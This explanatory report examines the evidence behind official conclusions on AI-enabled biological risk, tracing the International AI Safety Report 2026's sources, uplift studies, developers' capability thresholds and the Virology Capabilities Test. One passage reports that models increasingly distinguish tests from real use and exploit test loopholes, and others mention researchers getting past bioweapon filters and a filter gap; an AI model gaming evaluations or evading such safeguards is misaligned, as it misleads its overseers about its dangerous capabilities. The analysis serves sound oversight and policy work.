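# The evidence behind government conclusions on AI-enabled biological risk

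## Who assesses AI-enabled biological risk, and on what kinds of evidence

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence makes it easier for people to cause harm with germs or toxins, whether deliberately or by accident. Most of the concern is about deliberate misuse, and whether a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude could help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made otherwise. Several governments, and expert panels with government backing, have published official assessments of this risk. Governments are also spending money on the problem. In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab backed by up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

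The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, after testing failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help people with little or no laboratory training develop biological weapons.

The panel is reporting the results of tests that developers (the companies that train and release AI models) ran or arranged. To trace the evidence, a reader would go from the summary to the pages on biological and chemical risks, which begin on page 64, and then to the reference list, which begins on page 157. The references lead to the system cards, in which developers report their tests and safeguards. Readers often can't trace the evidence further, because developers keep many of their test questions private.

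A developer that cannot rule out dangerous help from its model has not shown that the model provides it. The model may have done alarmingly well in tests, or the tests may have been too weak to settle the question, and the published sentence would read the same in both cases. The "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues still gives officials a reason to publish conclusions in this form. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

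### The main official assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest backing. World leaders asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the 2026 edition is the second. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a team of more than 30 writers, who write for policymakers and list their sources. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer warns that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments may also pass on only some of its findings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), updated in June 2026, briefly summarises the findings. The summary gives cyberattacks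 as its example of malicious use and does not mention biology.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after their release, published its first public overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing in areas including biology and chemistry, and names government, industry and researchers as the users. Most of the evidence is AISI's own, so anyone who wants to check it will depend more on how much AISI discloses about each test than on a list of references.

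The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit that advises the government, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. The Defense Department commissioned the report, and a committee of outside experts wrote it with full references, largely from published research. The committee focused more on specialised AI tools that work with biological data, such as protein-design software, than on chatbots.

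The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) is required by the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021. The National Intelligence Council prepared the latest edition with all the agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released it on 18 March 2026. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) names the president, the cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces as the assessment's readers, and the assessment's foreword adds Congress and the public. The assessment has no source list. It credits outside bodies for some figures, such as a count of armed conflicts from a peace research institute in Oslo, but not for its judgments on biological weapons. It offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting".

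The 2026 edition of this assessment contains little on AI and biology, and it does not give the agencies' view on AI-enabled bioweapons. The pages on AI mention its potential to aid in weapons design, but not which kinds of weapons. The closest passage is in the part on weapons of mass destruction, where the agencies write, without mentioning AI, that advances in biotechnology, including bioinformatics, synthetic biology and genome editing, "could" lead to novel biological threats. This is weaker wording than they use for existing capabilities, where they write that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" maintain the ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins.

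The most recent of the five is a speech by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In his annual threat update on 13 October 2026, he said that AI has the potential to help make destructive bioweapons, though this has not yet happened. This account comes from *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent. MI5 has published its own text online, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* links to it. A speech of this kind is for the general public and has no bibliography.

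These five assessments do not all cover the same tools or the same people. Bengio and colleagues deal with general-purpose AI and, in the sentence above, with novices. The National Academies committee dealt mainly with specialised tools, which are most useful to people who already know some biology. The American agencies write mostly about state weapons programmes, while McCallum said he was worried about attackers of comparatively low sophistication. Where two of the assessments seem to disagree, they may just be about different people, so it would be a mistake to count all five for or against a single proposition.

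### From a capable model to an actual harm

A model that answers biology questions well can lead to harm only if every requirement for an attack is met. Someone must intend harm. That person or group then needs information about what to make and how to make it, materials and equipment, and the laboratory skill to do the work. They must also produce enough of a biological agent that works and get it to the intended victims.

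Evidence about a model bears on some links far more than on others. Questioning a model tests the information link directly. It also tests part of the skill link, because much laboratory skill is working out why something went wrong, and a model can advise on that. But a model cannot do the handwork, and researchers have to watch people work to find out whether its advice makes up for inexperience. Access to materials depends on suppliers, licences and sellers' checks on their customers. A model might help someone plan around these obstacles, but its test scores do not show how well the checks work. Production and use are even harder to study from a model's answers. No examination of a model can show intent, although a developer's records of what its customers ask for may give a hint.

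A little arithmetic shows why it matters which link a test covers. For a given group of would-be attackers, the chance of success is roughly a product:

P(success) = P(information) × P(materials) × P(skill) × P(production) × P(use)

Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. Suppose that, without AI, half of such people would find the information they need. A perfect AI adviser would raise that probability from 0.5 to 1, which could at most double the overall chance. If only one in fifty would have found it, the same adviser could multiply the chance by fifty. Nobody knows the true values, and much of the argument over AI and bioweapons is about what they are. A model's high score on a written test alarms people who think that attackers mostly fail for lack of expert advice, but doesn't impress those who think that attackers mostly fail at the lab work.

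The formula leaves out how the links affect one another. Someone who expects good help may attempt something they would otherwise have abandoned, so better information can increase the number of people with intent. Advice on a failed experiment may help with both skill and production. A test of a single link can therefore understate a model's total effect. It can also overstate that effect if the other links hold most people back whatever the model tells them.

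Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and that testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. A low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks such an ability.

### How researchers test the links

The central quantity in this field is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this by comparing people with and without access to a model. Suppose 100 people try to work out why a batch of home-made yoghurt did not set. Of the 50 who have only the internet, 20 find the cause. Of the 50 who also have a chatbot, 30 find it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, which can also be expressed as a factor of 1.5. If one person in the first group and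 three in the second had succeeded, the factor would be 3, but the difference would be only 4 points, and a couple of lucky guesses could explain it.

The same chatbot would look far more useful if the first group had no internet, so the alternative matters as much as the count. "Uplift" can also mean any boost in ability, and McCallum seems to have used it that way when he warned, in the report carried by Egypt Independent, that low-sophistication actors might get a "capability uplift" from AI.

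A study's results also depend on who takes part, and researchers define "novice" differently. One study might count a history graduate who has never held a pipette as a novice, and another might count a second-year biology student. A chatbot could help one of them a great deal and the other hardly at all.

Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so testers more often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they score models, often against human experts. A benchmark might, for example, consist of 200 multiple-choice questions on why tomato seedlings wilt. A model that outscores professional growers on it can pick out right answers, but a beginner using that model would not necessarily keep more seedlings alive, because the beginner also has to notice what is wrong, describe it properly, and follow the advice.

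Nobody can lawfully or safely ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers use a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. The results apply to the dangerous task only to the extent that the two are similar. Outsiders may find that similarity hard to judge, because a full description of it could help an attacker.

Some proxy tasks need only a computer, while others take place in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. The distinction matters because lab work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced cheesemaker, for example, can feel when the curd is ready to cut, but a beginner can't learn that from written instructions. A chatbot that looks at photographs and answers follow-up questions offers more than written instructions do, but only experiments with people doing lab work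 can show how much of the gap it closes.

### Kinds of evidence, and what to ask of them

Official assessments draw on a few kinds of evidence. For each, it helps to know who produced it, who can see it, and which step between AI use and biological harm it tests.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Who can see it | Links it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in system cards | Developers, sometimes with outside contractors | Anyone can read the summary; few see the questions and answers | Information; advice on laboratory work |
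| Government testing | AISI in the UK; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US | The public sees selected results; officials and the developer see more | Information; advice on laboratory work |
| Uplift studies | Developers, governments, universities and non-profits | Usually anyone, through a paper, with sensitive details left out | Information; laboratory skill, if the study takes place in a wet lab |
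| Expert panels, forecasts and desk studies | Committees and researchers | Usually anyone | Any link, but through judgment rather than measurement |
| Classified intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Officials with clearance | Intent; also materials, production and use |
| Company reports of misuse | Developers, from their own records of use | The public sees the cases that developers choose to publish | Intent; attempts to get information |

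Who produces the evidence matters partly because of incentives. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find it harmless, but it may also have a reason to emphasise the danger, since a warning about what a model can do can also advertise it. Government testers do not sell models, but they depend on developers for early access. Producers and reviewers also sometimes overlap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models are part of the subject, are among the industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, and staff from the AI Security Institute (AISI) serve in its secretariat. Such review catches mistakes, but it also means that the same few organisations are involved at several stages. AISI states that it shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, so more than one official assessment could rely on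 the same test without readers being able to tell.

Most of the public evidence concerns the information and advice that models can give, while intelligence agencies and developers hold most of the evidence on intent. Readers who rely on public documents will therefore know much more about what models can explain than about whether anyone is trying to use them to make a weapon.

Developers produced or paid for the evidence behind the conclusion about the 2025 models, and the public can read their summaries. Which link the tests covered, and how well, depends on the documents that Bengio and colleagues cite.

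## What the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites on biology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers biological and chemical risks on pages 64 to 70, where it cites 81 different sources. Eighteen of them (22%) have an asterisk in the reference list. The asterisk marks "industry-affiliated references", meaning papers that a for-profit AI developer released or whose authors mostly work for one. OpenAI produced eight, and Anthropic and Google produced four each. The other two are research papers, one on a system that automates scientific discovery and one on a language model for proteins.

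Readers can check the count because the reference list is numbered broadly in the order in which sources first appear. The 74 sources numbered 528 to 601 first appear in these pages, and another seven (2, 7, 30, 32, 33, 55 and 197) were first cited in earlier chapters. Together they are a small part of the full list, which has 1,451 references according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author.

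Counting each source once gives a paper cited for a single remark about indoor air the same weight as a document cited repeatedly. There are 116 citations in total, including those in boxes and captions, and 39 of them (34%) are to industry sources, which are marked with an asterisk. On average, the report cites an industry source about twice and any other source little more than once.

Some industry work also lacks an asterisk. Two of the 81 sources come from the Frontier Model Forum, which Bengio and colleagues call "an AI industry consortium". Neither has one, presumably because the Forum is not a for-profit company. The papers on AlphaFold and AlphaMissense, two protein-analysis tools from Google DeepMind, have none either, although the definition should cover them because the company's staff wrote most of both. Adding these four would raise the industry's share to 22 of 81 sources, or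 27%.

### Where the industry sources fall

The industry sources bunch together in the passages about chatbots and other general-purpose models.

| Part of the seven pages | Citations | Of which to sources with an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, with boxes on developers' decisions and on the difficulty of assessment | 26 | 10 |
| What general-purpose models can do | 26 | 13 |
| Specialised biological and chemical tools | 22 | 2 |
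| Changes since the 2025 edition | 10 | 7 |
| Evidence gaps | 5 | 3 |
| Safeguards and policy | 27 | 4 |
| Total | 116 | 39 |

Half of the citations on what general-purpose models can do are to work by developers. Of the 22 citations on specialised tools, the National Academies committee's main subject, two are to developers' work, and both are to the same Google DeepMind paper on a protein-design system. Most of the other citations are to work from universities, think tanks and scientific journals. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 index of biological AI tools by Webster and colleagues, who judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

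Access probably explains much of the difference. Academics build many of the specialised tools and can study them freely. Companies own the leading chatbots and can test them with safeguards off, but outsiders studying what the chatbots would reveal about dangerous biology usually have to use the public versions, which refuse many such questions.

The report cites 17 different sources on what general-purpose models can do, and seven of them (41%) have an asterisk. The overall share is lower because it includes the passages on safeguards and policy. Those passages cite sources on screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks, developing antiviral drugs and other measures that would be worth discussing regardless of what chatbots could do.

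### One system card, cited eight times

Reference 33 is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite it eight times, twice as often as any other source in these pages. Two of the citations are for Anthropic's decision to add safeguards. The other six are for the kinds of information models can give, how quickly novices can find it, the results of a trial with human participants, a chart of model scores, the overall judgment about progress since the 2025 edition, and the remark that chemical risks have had less testing than biological ones.

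The trial matters most. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a "recently published real-world uplift study" in which models without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with proxy tasks compared with internet access alone. Their only source for it is the system card. Their sentence does not name Anthropic, so a reader has to look up reference 33 to learn that the result comes from the company that makes the model. "Real-world" could also mislead, because it means that the researchers measured how people performed. Nobody in the trial tried to make a weapon.

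Two older trials, both published in 2024, had contrary results. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND published one, and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published the other. Bengio and colleagues report that such studies found little or no effect, generally short of statistical significance. They discount these results because the participants may have been unrepresentative, the groups were small, and models have since improved. The results of another trial, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, had not been reported when they wrote.

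On this basis, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". That description depends on a single document, Anthropic's system card. The other two trials with results found little or no uplift, so without the card the case for uplift would rest on how models score in tests. Anthropic's result could still be right, since its trial was more recent than the other two and the company could use a version of the model that outsiders could not easily get. But the report cites no independent replication of the trial and says larger studies are needed to confirm the results.

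The International AI Safety Report 2026 is less careful in its summary of what changed since January 2025. It says that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" suggest that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone. For this it cites Anthropic's system card, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, and a virology benchmark. Elsewhere, it describes only the first of these as a comparison of people with and without a model. The plural "studies" therefore makes the evidence from human participants sound broader than it is.

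The chart of model scores has a similar problem. It plots the best result over time on several benchmarks as a percentage of human experts' scores, and the leading models approach or pass 100% on many of them. All four of its sources are developers' documents (two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google). The lines follow the highest reported score, so they depend on which tests the companies chose to run and publish.

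### Evidence from outside the companies

Some of the evidence that models know a great deal of practical biology comes from outside the AI developers. Götting and colleagues published the virology benchmark in 2025, and their paper has no asterisk. They found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts they tested at working out what had gone wrong in virology experiments. Bengio and colleagues cite it together with Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, also from 2025. Justen co-authored the first paper too, so the two are not entirely independent. Researchers outside the companies also supplied the evidence that people can get past the filters meant to block dangerous questions.

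For the opposing view, that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hold novices back, the report cites a 2025 conference paper by Peppin and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, and two works from 2014: Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and an article on tacit knowledge by Revill and Jefferson. The 2014 works appeared eight years before ChatGPT, so they can show that expertise was hard to pass on in the past, but not whether a chatbot that answers questions at any hour changes that.

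This leaves a gap in the evidence on the point where the two sides disagree. Bengio and colleagues write that models can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, citing the o1 system card and the virology benchmark. A benchmark tests whether a model gives correct advice, while the historical works describe how hard weapons work was without such advice. Neither kind of source shows how a beginner performs in a laboratory with a chatbot's help, nor does any other source that the report cites with results.

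The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced or co-produced three of the sources. None is marked with an asterisk, and together they account for six citations. One is the index of biological tools by Webster and colleagues, and another is the source for a diagram of how weapons development proceeds. The third, a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues, is the only source for the statement that "some experts" think general-purpose AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than internet access alone does. Richard Moulange of the think tank co-wrote that report and the index, and is also a member of the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*.

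None of the 81 sources is a published government test of a developer's model, by either AISI or its US counterpart, CAISI. The few government or intergovernmental documents cover matters such as detecting attacks and laboratory safety. Timing is part of the reason, because the International AI Safety Report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out that month. The writers did not object to AISI's work in principle, since they use its results elsewhere, for instance in a chart on whether models could copy themselves to new computers. If government tests influenced the pages on biology at all, it was probably through what developers chose to mention in their system cards.

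### Six claims and their sources

The table lists six of the main claims about general-purpose models and novices. The last column shows what would be left without the sources marked with an asterisk.

| Claim | Sources cited | Who produced them | Left without the industry sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out help to novices | Five system cards | OpenAI (2), Anthropic (2), Google (1) | Nothing |
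| Models can give detailed instructions and help with laboratory problems | Five system cards and two benchmark papers | OpenAI (3), Anthropic (1), Google (1); Götting and colleagues; Justen | Two benchmark papers with a shared author |
| The best models approach or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks | Four system cards | OpenAI (2), Anthropic (1), Google (1) | Nothing under the chart itself, but Götting and colleagues and Justen support a similar claim |
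| People did substantially better on proxy tasks with a model than with the internet alone | One system card | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Earlier trials found little or no effect | Two trial reports | RAND; OpenAI | RAND's trial |
| Equipment, materials and complex procedures still hold novices back | A conference paper, a book and a journal article | Peppin and colleagues; Ben Ouagrham-Gormley; Revill and Jefferson | All three |

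An entry of "Nothing" is more serious in some rows than in others. It matters less for the first claim, which is about why companies made certain decisions, because their own documents are the natural place to look. But the single sentence in the summary doesn't distinguish between the companies' reasons. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards, but it could not rule out that further tests would find some. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence and took what it called a "precautionary approach". Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off an early warning alert, which is some kind of positive signal and not just a failure to rule something out.

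The fourth claim differs because it is about how much a model helps people, which anyone with access and money could in principle check. The concentration of industry sources therefore matters more than their 22% share. Adding ten papers on antiviral drugs would lower the share, and dropping the passages on DNA screening would raise it, but neither would change the strength of the evidence about chatbots. Removing one system card, however, would take away the only trial with a clearly positive result and turn "mixed" evidence from human participants into evidence of little or no effect.

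The executive summary does not mention the trial. Its paragraph on biology contains a statement that models can provide relevant information, the statement about developers' decisions, and a warning that it remains hard to assess how much material barriers still constrain people. A minister who read only the summary would rely on the companies' judgment of their own test results, not directly on Anthropic's trial.

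### How the writers drafted it

The UK government commissioned the report, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). AISI houses the secretariat, which provides operational support. Of the 14 secretariat members listed as contributors, nine are from AISI and five are from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members of the advisory panel.

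Subject specialists from outside the team reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior academic advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and, according to Bengio and colleagues, made changes "where appropriate". The 18 industry reviewers included the three developers whose documents dominate the passages on chatbots. The published report does not describe what any reviewer asked for or what the writers changed as a result, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company's comments weakened a claim, strengthened one or only corrected a factual detail.

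The writers list affiliations with universities, research institutes, think tanks and a few independent posts. None lists a job at a company that develops leading models, which offers some protection against company influence. They probably relied on system cards because they wanted recent evidence on the most capable models and found that the developers had published most of it.

Members of the writing group co-wrote nine of the 81 sources. Nicole Wheeler, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, co-wrote four, mostly about screening orders for synthetic DNA. Moulange co-wrote two. Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani contributed to the paper by Peppin and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite three times, mainly for doubts about how much AI adds to the risk. Casper and Bommasani each co-wrote one other source.

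This is common in a small field, where the people qualified to write a summary have often done some of the research. The writers cite their own work both for the view that AI makes weapons development easier and for doubts about that view. But phrases such as "some experts argue" can refer to people on the team, and readers can discover this only by comparing the list of contributors with the references. The informal reviewers also include people whose work is cited, among them Götting and two of his co-authors on the virology benchmark, Dan Hendrycks and Seth Donoughe.

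### What the writers say is missing

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are "rare, expensive, and constrained by legal and ethical considerations". Researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons may break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the results could also create an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from true information. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria.

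The International AI Safety Report 2026 also states that relevant data is often classified, particularly on how states use AI. It cites no source for this, and none of its 81 references on biology is an intelligence assessment. The full reference list includes the 2025 edition of the US *Annual Threat Assessment*, but its number places it with the sources on cyberattacks. The pages on biology therefore provide almost no evidence on whether anyone intends to use AI to cause biological harm.

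Even the unclassified results are incomplete, because developers and other testers report their findings in varying detail and withhold some as too sensitive. Most tests examine one model or tool at a time, but an attacker could combine several. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the tests understate or overstate the risk, and they do not estimate the size of the error.

The report also leaves open who would gain most from AI. AI might mainly make capable people more efficient, or it might bring in novices who could not have started without it. On this question, the report cites a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, which predates the current generation of chatbots. The question is central to the statement about developers' decisions, which is specifically about novices, and here too there was little recent research to cite.

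### Later updates

The team behind the report also publishes shorter "key updates" between editions, which could in principle have replaced some of the sources. However, the two known updates came out before the 2026 edition. Bengio described the first as a bridge to that edition when the International AI Safety Report announced it in October 2025. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian government's page for the second update, last updated on 1 June 2026, still lists it as the second of two since January 2025.

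On 1 July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report that covers security as part of one of its seven subject areas, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel has its own mandate, and its report does not amend the February report or its references. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. In the press release, he warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users.

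## Developers' system cards and the benchmarks in them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach their conclusions about biological risk in much the same way. A developer describes the attack it fears, chooses a level of ability at which it will add safeguards, tests the model, asks experts to probe it, and then decides how to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, give enough detail to follow the whole process.

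### From a feared attack to a release decision

OpenAI and Anthropic each start with two threat scenarios. In the first, people without specialist training make a known biological or chemical weapon. In the second, a more capable group develops a new one. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach, according to its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Its staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

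OpenAI and Anthropic both set a capability threshold for each scenario. OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", covers models that can give novices meaningful help to create known severe threats. Its upper threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without a human. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Its upper threshold, CB-2, covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit.

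Nobody can measure a model directly against descriptions like these, so OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It runs four sets of questions on those subjects and chooses an "indicative threshold" for each, usually the score of an expert who does better than 80% of the others. A model that passes can answer such questions as well as a good scientist, but the further inference that a novice with those answers could make a weapon depends on the hypothesis.

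Experts then probe the model in long, open-ended sessions known as red-teaming. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to score its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model's advice saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. With panels this small, replacing one or two people could change the result.

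Anthropic also ran an exercise with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell these teams' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the two on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift.

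The developer's staff then have to interpret the results. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. That sounds close to the CB-2 threshold, which is about replacing rare specialists. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, because the model produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The conclusion is reasonable, since a written plan to protect a crop is far from a working weapon, but someone else could have reached a different one from the same results.

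The decision determines which safeguards a model gets and who can use it with fewer of them. The safeguards for Mythos 5.1 include filters that block dangerous conversations, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work must apply for Mythos.

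Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company first released models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

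### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Those filters were part of Anthropic's response to its tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of test, from knowledge questions to a trial with human participants. Based on these tests, the company said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's explanation that it was taking a "precautionary and provisional action" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

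OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August as High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind had slightly stronger evidence for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached the company's early warning threshold. The company sets this threshold below its critical level to give itself time to prepare.

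Suppose ability ran from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 60, and a developer's tests placed a model between 45 and 75. The developer could neither show nor rule out that the model was over the threshold. Better tests might narrow the range to 50–55, which is below the threshold, or to 65–70, which is above it. Worse tests might give a range of 20–90, and the developer would still truthfully report that it could not rule the danger out. Anthropic mentioned improvements in its models' knowledge and capabilities, so weak tests were not the whole explanation for Opus 4.

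Acting on such a result can still be right, given the harm a mistake might do. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, thought the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but they also thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its safeguards. People who disagree about how dangerous the models are can support the same precaution, so officials can learn little about which side is right from the fact that three companies took precautions.

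OpenAI words its conclusions more firmly when it has stronger evidence. In August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By the model's release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra "meets" that threshold. On biology, Astra's system card says only that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", similar to OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT Agent more than a year earlier. The wording probably differs partly because cyberattacks are easier to test. Researchers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether it gets in, but nobody can run the equivalent test with a pathogen. Astra found two previously unknown flaws in the cyber tests.

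A developer's precautionary classification of one model can also carry over to the next. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as passing because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that the company had "conservatively treated" as passing. Anthropic adds that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. This makes sense for a company deciding how to release a product, but governments most want to know whether the model has crossed the threshold, and that may remain unresolved indefinitely.

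The wording also changes slightly when official assessments repeat it. Bengio and colleagues kept the essential point, that testing had not ruled out the danger, but they described the people who might get help as novices. Anthropic's threshold covers anyone with a basic technical background, which would include a biology graduate with three years of practical classes. If a speechwriter then shortened the sentence to "AI could help novices make bioweapons", it would become a claim about the models' abilities instead of the tests' limits.

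### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test appears in both developers' system cards and independent research. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, created it with the Center for AI Safety, and Götting and colleagues described it in the 2025 paper that Bengio and colleagues cite. The test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's. They intended the answers to be impossible to find online, and many questions depend on tacit knowledge.

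Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because a question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024.

SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists, who answered questions in their own sub-areas and could use the internet. They scored 22.1% on average. Harsh marking helps explain this low score, because an answer counts only if it judges every statement in the question correctly. If every question had six statements and an expert judged each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, that expert would get full marks on only about 26% of the questions (0.8⁶). On the same assumptions, the experts' average score corresponds to judging about 78% of the statements correctly, and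 a model's score of 58% corresponds to about 91%. The model is still clearly ahead on this measure, but by about 13 percentage points rather than 36.

The best-known result is that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, or about 34 of these 36 people. The 94% is o3's ranking against them, not the share of questions it answered correctly.

Developers also judge the same test by different standards. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert who outscores 80% of the others. The choice of standard no longer matters much, because the newest models score far above both. Mythos 5.1 got 58%. Astra got 56% by OpenAI's count, 63% if refusals count as successes, and 58% when SecureBio tested it and left out the questions it refused.

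Smaller differences in score mean very little. Anthropic recently changed the software it uses to run the test. Its Opus 5 model scored higher than its Mythos 5 model with the old version (59% to 56%) but lower with the new one (55% to 59%). A government that used the test to rank companies' models could get a different order by changing the software.

### What written questions leave out

Multiple-choice questions describe the problem and list the possible answers, and removing the list can make a test much harder. Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that models scored so high on LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of laboratory knowledge from the research organisation FutureHouse, that the test could barely register further improvement. OpenAI rewrote 108 LAB-Bench questions about faulty procedures so that the model had to write its own answers. More than a year later, Astra scored 41%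 on the rewritten questions, or 45% with refusals counted as successes. Both scores are below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its expert standard.

A benchmark score also counts every wrong answer equally, but a wrong answer sets some users back more than others. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave quantities that turned out to be guesses, made errors of scale, and, until challenged, assured people that practical obstacles would not be a problem. Users who knew how to question the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into the next step. A virologist might therefore benefit greatly from a model that is right 58% of the time, while a novice who can't tell which answers are wrong might benefit much less.

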